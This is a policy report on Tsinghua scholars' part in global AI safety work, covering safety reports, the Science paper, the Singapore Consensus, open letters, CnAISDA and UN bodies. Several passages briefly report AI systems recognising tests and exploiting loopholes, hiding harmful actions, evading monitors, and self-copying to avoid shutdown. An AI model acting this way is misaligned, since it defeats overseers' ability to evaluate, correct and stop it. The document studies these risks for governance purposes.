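The interim edition involved 75 experts, and the first full edition, published in January 2025, involved about 100. Bengio added a note to the full edition about the test results of o3, an OpenAI model announced after the writers had finished. Both editions covered a wide range of harms, including bias and violations of privacy and copyright. In 2026 the writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies such as the UN Scientific Panel.

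In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Participants at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai seven months earlier had based their demands on the same problem. Several people contributed to both the report and the Shanghai statement, so the report is not fully independent confirmation, but its writers had to satisfy a much wider group of reviewers.

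### The 2024 paper in *Science*

Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper had 25 authors, with Bengio and Hinton listed first. A first version came out in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting. A fourth Chinese author, Gao Qiqi, came from a law and politics university in Shanghai.

The authors argued that companies were trying to build systems that could plan and act on their own, but researchers did not know how to make them reliably pursue their developers' intended aims. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They warned that a system with the wrong aims might win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other machines to avoid being switched off. In the worst case, they wrote, people could irreversibly lose control, and humanity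 could become marginal or extinct.

The paper recommended that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Some of this money would go to basic problems, such as understanding how AI systems work internally and overseeing systems that know more than their overseers. The rest would go to detecting dangerous abilities and developing defences that would still work if the basic research failed.

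The paper's main proposal for regulation was a set of rules that would take effect automatically when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Strict requirements would apply at once if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. This was an answer to the objection that nobody can write good rules for systems that do not exist yet, since legislators would agree on the response in advance and events would determine when it applied. The paper also called for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit those systems' autonomy in important social roles, and stop their development if necessary. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks within acceptable limits.

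Like the Beijing red lines, the automatic rules depend on reliable tests. But the paper was more specific about what governments should do than most statements of that period. Four months later, participants in the IDAIS meeting in Venice proposed a similar system of thresholds and safety cases.

Even a co-author may not support every figure in a paper. Only two months before this paper came out, Zhang said he preferred a safety share below a third.

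### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus concerns research rather than regulation. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account by Singaporean officials, reports that they came from 11 countries.

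*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists Xue and Zhang, both from Tsinghua, among its first eight authors. These eight are in alphabetical order, from Bengio to Zhang, and then the alphabet starts again, which suggests that the eight had a leading part in the work. Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum is further down the list.

The text divides safety research into three areas:

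- **Development** covers how to build a trustworthy system, including how to specify what people want from it and how to train it to behave accordingly.
- **Assessment** covers how to measure a system's abilities and the harm it could cause, so that developers and outside auditors can judge the risk.
- **Control** covers what people can do once a system is in use, such as monitoring it, intervening when it misbehaves and making society better able to withstand failures.

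The division is based on "defence in depth", an engineering principle in which each layer of protection makes up for faults in the others. If training leaves a system with a dangerous tendency, testers may find it, and if they miss it, monitoring may still limit the damage. The layers help less when they share a weakness; for example, a model that can hide its behaviour from testers might also hide it from monitors.

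The participants also looked for research that competitors would want to share. Rival aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information because a crash harms confidence in the whole industry, and AI developers might likewise share methods for verifying claims or preventing loss of control. Such sharing is a practical basis for cooperation between China and the United States because neither has to trust the other's intentions. But some safety research also makes models more useful, and companies may be reluctant to share it.

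Agreeing on research was probably easier than agreeing on regulation. The Consensus does not require any country to limit its companies, and it covers so much of the field that a funder would still have to decide what to pay for first. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes it as a "living document" and still invites comments from researchers.

### Three public statements

People at Tsinghua have signed three well-known statements from Western organisations, published in May 2023, September 2025 and October 2025. The later two asked for much more than the first.

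The first was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng Yi as the three Chinese signatories. Zhan was then an assistant professor at Tsinghua and worked at Zhang's institute, AIR. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* displays hundreds of signatories, including others from Wuhan University and the Chinese AI company SenseTime, but not Yao, Xue or Fu.

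The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, during the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, the think tank The Future Society, and Russell's centre at Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The call's main page lists Zhang, Yao and Xue among its prominent supporters. The full list, *Individual Signatories*, adds Zhan and I-AIIG's Liang Zheng but does not include Fu. It also includes Tang Jie, who signed as founder of Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI uses abroad, and did not mention his Tsinghua post.

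One month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The institute named Yao as a signatory in its newsletter, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that both Yao and Zhang had signed. It is unclear whether other Tsinghua scholars did.

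| Tsinghua scholar | Extinction risk, May 2023 | Red lines, September 2025 | Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Yao | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Not listed | Signed | Unclear |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Signed | Signed | Unclear |
| Liang Zheng | Not listed | Signed | Unclear |
| Tang Jie | Not listed | Signed for Z.ai | Unclear |
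| Fu Ying | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear |

The red lines call had the broadest support at Tsinghua, with signatories from computer science, industry research and public policy. None of the university's institutes signed as an organisation, but the Beijing Academy of AI, Zeng's institute and Z.ai did.

### A priority, a limit and a prohibition

The 2023 sentence identified a danger and its relative importance but did not propose a response, so signatories could still argue for more research, a treaty or a complete halt. The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and to show how many shared it.

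The red lines call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that they can verify and enforce. As of early December 2026, they had not done so. The limits could apply to what people do with AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to what a system itself does, such as copying itself without permission. Companies could keep building more capable systems as long as they stayed within the limits. The signatories did not agree on a list of limits. The organisers offer examples and leave the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so the call is less specific than the IDAIS statement from Beijing, which sets out five red lines.

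The organisers also left out the word "extinction". One of them explained in the discussion below *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because policymakers found this more concrete and because loss of control would come before most of the worst outcomes. The change may have helped with some signatories, but Yao, Zhang and Xue hardly needed it, since all three had already put their names to the warning about extinction in Science.

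Several readers of the post objected to the organisers' historical examples. The organisers had cited the 1970s Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree to ban something dangerous. One reader pointed out that the treaty had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The organisers replied that this was why they had called for verification and enforcement in their text. The objection still matters for red lines on AI, because software is harder to inspect than a weapons factory.

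Red lines allow developers to build a system unless it crosses a limit, whereas the superintelligence statement would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell, who signed both, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause extinction (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He is partly right, since the prohibition has conditions for ending it, but it goes beyond an ordinary safety rule because a developer could meet every technical standard and still have to wait for public support.

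It is also unclear where the prohibition would begin. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all such tasks. Under the second, higher threshold, companies could build much more capable AI before they had to stop. The statement sets no deadline and does not name anyone who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists and the public had agreed. A Chinese signatory could take "the public" to mean people in China, in each country that develops AI, or in the whole world.

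The calls for red lines and for a prohibition on superintelligence overlap in practice. When a reader asked why the examples of red lines did not include superintelligence, one of the organisers answered that a limit on self-improvement would stop systems before they reached it. A strict limit could have much the same effect as the prohibition, but someone who supports red lines might accept self-improvement with human approval, as the Beijing signatories did.

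### How much a signature reveals

Signing a statement shows that someone agrees with it enough to support it publicly. The evidence is stronger when the statement calls for something specific or when the person keeps signing similar ones. Zhang signed all three statements, founded IDAIS and co-wrote the Science paper, so his concern about severe risks is probably more than politeness. His signature on the superintelligence statement is also notable because AIR works with companies that develop language models. The signature does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or how much progress in AI he would give up to prevent one.

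The red lines list includes several senior Tsinghua scholars as well as Audrey Tang, whom the organisers introduce as Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and its institutions are usually careful about how Taiwanese officials appear beside them. The scholars' signatures suggest that they thought the subject worth some political awkwardness, although early signatories may not have known who else would join.

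A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Yao is missing from the 2023 list, but five months later he signed the Ditchley statement, which warned of an existential risk to humanity. He may not have been invited to sign in May, or he may have preferred to help write a statement himself. Fu also signed three IDAIS statements but not the red lines call. As a former diplomat, she might object to a deadline or to the form of a public campaign while accepting most of the content.

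The examples accompanying the red lines call include a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which would be sensitive in China. The organisers point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, have adopted this principle. They also warn that the examples may not reflect every signatory's views, so nobody can cite Xue's or Yao's signature as a protest against Chinese surveillance.

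Company founders have a practical reason to call for international rules. Tang's company, Z.ai, competes with developers that may not slow down voluntarily, and an enforceable agreement would bind them all. Tang may be sincerely concerned, but his signature does not commit Z.ai to delaying a model before its competitors have to.

Xue signed in support of red lines as dean of Schwarzman College. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. His signature is evidence that someone with access to the government favours binding limits on AI and could say so publicly in September 2025. It does not necessarily reflect official policy, since Chinese officials can listen to him without adopting his view.

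## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Yao, Xue and Fu helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of eight existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Since its launch in Paris in February 2025, it has held meetings and hosted the release of voluntary commitments by Chinese companies, but it does not test AI models itself.

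### Competing bids

China took part in the AI summits before it had an institute. In November 2023, a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. China signed the summit's declaration, but it was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul the following May to link their institutes in an international network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Experts from Chinese institutions joined some sessions, but China was not a member.

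The reason is unclear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, that Chinese ministries may have been slow, or that officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that nobody invited. The lack of an institute was probably at least part of the reason.

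Interest within China grew during 2024. In June, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. In July the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting on economic and social policy for the next five years. According to Singer and colleagues, some people took this as a sign that leaders cared about frontier risks. But the decision did not specify any risks, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations.

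Several groups then tried to become the national institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. A Shanghai group started in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. In a speech at the United Nations that month, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which matches the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. A website with the same Chinese name already existed, but it listed no people or organisations. As late as early November, experts in Beijing told foreign colleagues that China had not yet announced its counterpart.

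CnAISDA eventually combined most of the candidates. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had surveyed government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work to the British and American institutes in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. In a note added in August 2025, IAPS reported that most of CnAISDA's members were already in that survey. The new Beijing and Shanghai groups did not become members. Zeng was still included through his other employer, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a member, and CnAISDA's website lists him as an expert.

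### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised it. Xue chaired the meeting and said that CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with safety institutes around the world, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Yao spoke about the growing number of Chinese safety researchers. More than 60 experts from China and abroad attended, by I-AIIG's count.

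The foreign speakers proposed a purpose for the new body. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who works on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, argued that governments can deal with deepfakes and misinformation mostly at home, but that preventing loss of control over AI depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes could be the foundation for that coordination. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to pass safety tests before release, as medicines do.

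Some later texts give the wrong founding date. The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo on Chinese statements about AI gives June 2025. The memo cites the study by Singer and colleagues, published on 16 June 2025, so MIRI probably mistook the publication date for the founding date. In October 2026, MIRI changed the date to February 2025.

### Members and structure

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* groups the eight founding members as follows:

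- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

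CCID is an unusual member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests alongside members mainly concerned with safety.

In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English and named ten experts without explaining what they did. Fu was not one of them, although she was the network's main public advocate. Elmgren, Singer and Guest found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language site in October.

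The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the British institute the blueprint for those in other countries. The institute is a government body with its own budget and staff, who test advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and do their own research. CnAISDA shares the British institute's original concern with catastrophic risks but has no budget or staff of its own for such work.

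Several members do test models. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI have checked, among other things, whether models produce content that the government considers harmful to China's image and whether they give advice on making dangerous chemicals. In March 2025, researchers from Tsinghua's IIIS and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, including Xu Wei, published a study that put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as war or a pandemic. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide them, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. A safety institute might do this kind of work, but the researchers did it for their own institutions. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would probably have to arrange it with one of the members.

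Fu said in Paris that China had chosen a network so that everyone could take part and share information. Singer and colleagues add a political reason, that the government did not have to choose between competing institutions. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, whose author attended several side events there, is more sceptical. It suggests that the design may only show that Chinese research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. These explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing between institutions.

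The founders claimed government support from the start, but no official confirmed it until July 2025. That month, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He did not say what the support was.

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order and uses the word for "network" instead of "association". The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security". Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners, while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. However, I-AIIG's English report on the launch put development first, so the members may not have followed a strict plan.

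### The six proposals

At the launch CnAISDA presented a document on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. It contains six proposals:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations as the central platform, in which safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
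2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups.
3. Work towards scientific agreement on risks and red lines, set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and spend more on safety research.
4. Share information about safety standards, regulation and research between governments, companies and research institutions.
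5. Cooperate on technical safeguards through international research networks, expert panels that identify and assess risks, and the exchange of safety tools.
6. Help developing countries to govern AI, for example with infrastructure, shared platforms for safety testing and policy exchanges.

The third proposal is the most significant. Its red lines and early-warning thresholds were already central to the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice, which Yao, Xue and Fu had signed, but this text came from a body that claimed government support. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI. The sixth proposal, by contrast, fits China's long-standing diplomatic emphasis on helping developing countries benefit from AI.

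The document has no deadlines and does not specify what CnAISDA's members would do themselves. The Chinese and English versions also differ. The Chinese text of the third proposal calls only for early warning about dangerous systems and does not mention thresholds. This makes it weaker, because setting a threshold requires agreeing in advance on how much danger is too much. The English version of the second proposal includes the manipulation of public opinion, while the Chinese version includes only the production and spread of false information.

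### Fu's case for the network

Fu introduced CnAISDA to a foreign audience on 10 February, the day before its launch, at a forum of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, where she shared a panel with Bengio. Asked why China had no safety institute, she said it had set up an equivalent, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She also teased Bengio about the length of his international safety report, which she had not finished and which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese.

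Two days later Fu (2025) made the argument in a newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She wrote that Chinese concern about safety has two levels. One is about present uses of AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and city management, where problems have already appeared and need regulation and technical solutions. The other is about future systems and requires international cooperation. She wrote that CnAISDA would let Chinese institutions pool their knowledge and take part in that cooperation.

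She added geopolitical interference as a third concern, accusing the United States of trying to block China's technological progress. In 2019 she had told Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Her point about rivalry is strong, but her account is one-sided because she does not consider whether China's actions had also damaged trust.

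### Are open models safer?

Fu and Bengio disagreed on the panel about whether developers should release their models openly, as most leading Chinese developers do. Fu argued that when outsiders can examine a model, they find its weaknesses sooner and developers can fix them. She accepted that openness carries risks, but she was more worried about large companies that reveal little about how their models work. She also thought open release suited the Chinese belief that AI should benefit people.

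Bengio objected that criminals can misuse an open model too. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese model DeepSeek, which is open, than in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fu reported both his objection and concession in her article, so she and Bengio were closer than the BBC headline suggests.

They were largely talking about different dangers. Openness helps when a model has an accidental fault that everyone wants to repair, but not when someone wants to exploit the fault, because releasing a corrected version does not change the copies people have already downloaded. Fu's argument is therefore convincing for models that can do limited harm, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Her position is also hard to reconcile with CnAISDA's first proposal,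 which calls for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading.

In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said the choice was not "black and white" because developers can give different levels of access. A company could, for instance, let independent researchers inspect a model without publishing it. This would provide some of the scrutiny Fu wanted, although the company would still decide who could inspect it.

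### The plenary in Shanghai

CnAISDA's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour session on development and safety at WAIC on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the first main forum or plenary at the conference to deal explicitly with safety. Yao, Xue, Bengio and Hinton took part. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning was notable because CAICT has a role in Chinese regulation.

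The session gave the scholars a prominent domestic platform, which CnAISDA had lacked in Paris. Elmgren and colleagues thought many in the audience at its Shanghai events were hearing for the first time about subjects such as technical verification and the wider risks from AI agents. Tsinghua's institutes could also hold such discussions without CnAISDA. During the same conference, CISS and I-AIIG co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Oxford groups.

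### The companies' commitments

The most concrete result of the plenary was a new version of safety commitments that Chinese companies had first signed on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, had published the original before CnAISDA's launch. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to:

- fund dedicated safety teams;
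- test their models for safety and security;
- protect data;
- secure their software and hardware;
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and AI in robots.

CAICT asked the companies to report by March 2025 on what they were doing. The commitments resemble those that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in 2024, but the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining risk levels at which a company must act. If no such levels are defined, a company can find a serious danger in testing and still release the model without breaking a specific promise.

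The July 2025 version left the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings. It did not define the frontier risks and no longer mentioned agents or robots. A seventh commitment was to take part in international dialogue on safety. CAICT and the alliance also launched a website with 43 common practices, though Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to show what individual companies did.

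It is not clear how many companies signed the new version. Concordia AI counted five additional signatories (the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE), which would bring the total to 22. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the second round. Both accounts may be right if the website kept the original 17 on its list without asking them to sign again.

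At a panel in Washington in April 2026, Xue said that "we organized a set of Chinese AI companies" to sign the updated commitments in Shanghai, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. By "we" he may have meant CnAISDA, which hosted the Shanghai event. But CAICT and the industry alliance had started the commitments and continued to collect information from the companies, so Tsinghua's contribution was probably a platform and an international audience.

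Neither version has binding enforcement, and the record of similar promises is poor. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

### Activity in 2026

CnAISDA organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at WAIC on 18 July 2026, with I-AIIG, IIIS and CISS among the co-hosts. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India.

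Much of the programme was about testing. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xu Wei also spoke about benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how well developers manage safety. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and what role safety institutes should have. I-AIIG does not mention new staff, a budget or an agreement with a foreign institute in its account.

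Members continued to run their own tests. CAICT's 2026 programme, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, includes tests of AI smartphones, coding models and platforms for developing large models. Many of these tests concern the security of products already in use, which is useful but different from checking whether a new model could escape control.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the planned official talks between China and the United States, CnAISDA brings together people who understand frontier risks but have no authority over companies, while the ministries with authority lack the expertise to evaluate the models. The American counterpart has a similar weakness, since it tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. But it is a government agency with its own testers,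 which makes the two awkward partners. The Asia Society thinks the talks could push China to concentrate testing in a few stronger CnAISDA members.

American policy is another obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts technology exports to listed organisations. The listing discourages technical cooperation with the academy, one of CnAISDA's main members, though it does not forbid conversation. According to the Asia Society, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026.

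CnAISDA may also face competition from Beijing's own diplomacy. After China proposed a world AI organisation in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The World AI Cooperation Organization started in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA held its dialogue there two days later, so it had not yet been replaced. The two can coexist because the new organisation is made up of governments, while CnAISDA deals with researchers and safety institutes.

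### A victory for the scholars or a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "a significant victory" for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. These experts adapted a British idea to Chinese politics and obtained government support within about fifteen months. They also got existential risk into the launch document as other countries were moving away from the subject. At the Paris summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Yao and Xue could have written a document about development alone if they had wanted only to please officials who care about growth.

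The other reading is that CnAISDA lets Beijing join international discussions without restricting its companies. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly because it wants to take part in global affairs. CnAISDA's English-only website and its launch at a foreign summit fit this explanation. So does the fact that it has no power over developers and supervises nobody, although the party's goal in 2024 was a system of supervision.

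This second reading needs some qualification. China does regulate its AI companies. Since 2023 it has required providers of generative AI to assess the safety of their services, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content, but it has avoided strict rules on catastrophic risks. China also didn't need CnAISDA to attend summits, since it had attended those at Bletchley and Seoul without it. It did lack a body that could deal with other countries' institutes, and CnAISDA's public record of doing so consists mostly of meetings.

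The two readings are partly about different people. The scholars' concern is probably sincere, since they signed earlier warnings, while the government can support the same network for diplomatic reasons. So far the second reading describes CnAISDA's work better. The first would be more convincing if the government gave CnAISDA a budget and testers, or required companies to submit their most capable models to one of its members before release.

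## Tsinghua at the United Nations

Tsinghua is active at the United Nations (UN) mainly as an organiser. It runs forums with UN agencies, hosts a research hub for the United Nations University and holds events alongside UN meetings. No one from Tsinghua has served on either of the expert bodies that the UN created to study AI. The Chinese seats on the High-level Advisory Body on AI went to Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan in 2023, and those on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went to Song Haitao and Wang Jian in February 2026.

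### The Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced the Advisory Body in New York on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley Park summit. It was meant to support international efforts to govern AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including officials, academics and company executives such as Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Zeng joined as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang, a specialist in data law, came from the China University of Political Science and Law, where she is now dean of the School of Artificial Intelligence and Law. Zeng has worked with several UN agencies. *Yi Zeng*, a profile by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

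In 2024 the Advisory Body published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its recommendations led to two institutions, the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 with a resolution that all member states endorsed, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). The panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments and others meet at the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it.

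Three UN organisations reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them to the panel for three years, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They serve in a personal capacity and assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Li (2026) reports in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* that Zhang Linghan also expected the panel to help coordinate the response to a global AI crisis, which would go well beyond the scientific assessments that Guterres described.

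Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese e-commerce group's cloud-computing business, and has directed the research institute Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. I-AIIG calls Song president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting. Li also calls him dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but Song probably holds a post within the university rather than running it.

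It is unclear whether anyone from Tsinghua applied for the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows 40 members of 37 nationalities, with no more than two from any country. The UN also wanted a balance of regions, disciplines and genders. Tsinghua's absence is therefore weak evidence that the UN, or Beijing, thinks less of its scholars.

The Chinese members also have ties to the Tsinghua group. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee, apparently the one Xue chairs. Wang is chief expert of an AI committee that China's internet regulator announced at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The committee's roughly 170 members include Zhang Ya-Qin, according to the South China Morning Post.

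### Xue's seat on another committee

Xue sits on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration. The committee advises the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body for development questions, on how governments can work better, including in public institutions, administration and finance, especially where these affect the UN's development goals for 2030.

The secretary-general nominates the committee's 24 members, and ECOSOC decides whether to appoint them. They normally serve for four years, again in a personal capacity. UN DESA's *CEPA members (2002-present)* lists Xue for both the 2021–2025 and 2025–2029 terms. Some other members work on AI in public services, but assessing frontier AI is not the committee's purpose, so the seat gives Xue no formal part in the UN's work on loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

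The biography that ECOSOC (2025) circulated with his nomination lists him first as a counsellor of China's State Council and then as a Tsinghua professor. He serves on the committee in a personal capacity, so he does not speak for the Chinese government, but he can still hold an advisory post in it.

### A forum with UN partners

I-AIIG has held the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum every year since 2020. The early forums brought together UN staff and senior Chinese officials. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) was the international supporting partner of the December 2021 forum. Speakers included two Chinese vice ministers, UNDP's representative in China and Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, the acting head of the UN technology envoy's office. Spatolisano described Guterres's proposal for a new body on global AI cooperation, according to Tsinghua University (2021).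 A foreign ministry arms control official told the forum that countries should regulate military uses of AI.

Yao's video message to the forum in 2021 dealt with privacy, data security and the effects of AI on society. The forum was not mainly about catastrophic risk. Yao signed the Ditchley statement on existential risk less than two years later.

Tsinghua co-hosted the 2025 forum in Melbourne with the University of Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Nearly 100 experts attended. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University (UNU), gave an opening speech, and the UN's special envoy for road safety spoke about AI in traffic management. Xue chaired the plenary session, whose speakers included Stuart Russell. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) mentions no Chinese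 ministers, so the Melbourne meeting was probably more academic than the one in 2021. Sharing the forum with foreign universities also makes it harder to dismiss as a Chinese government event.

I-AIIG runs a separate forum at WAIC each summer. The July 2026 forum drew more than 300 people and had support from the China offices of UNDP and UNICEF, UNESCO's East Asia office and UNU's institute in Macau. Alexander De Croo, the head of UNDP, gave the keynote. He argued that the success of AI should depend on whether it improves healthcare, farming and education, not only on technical breakthroughs.

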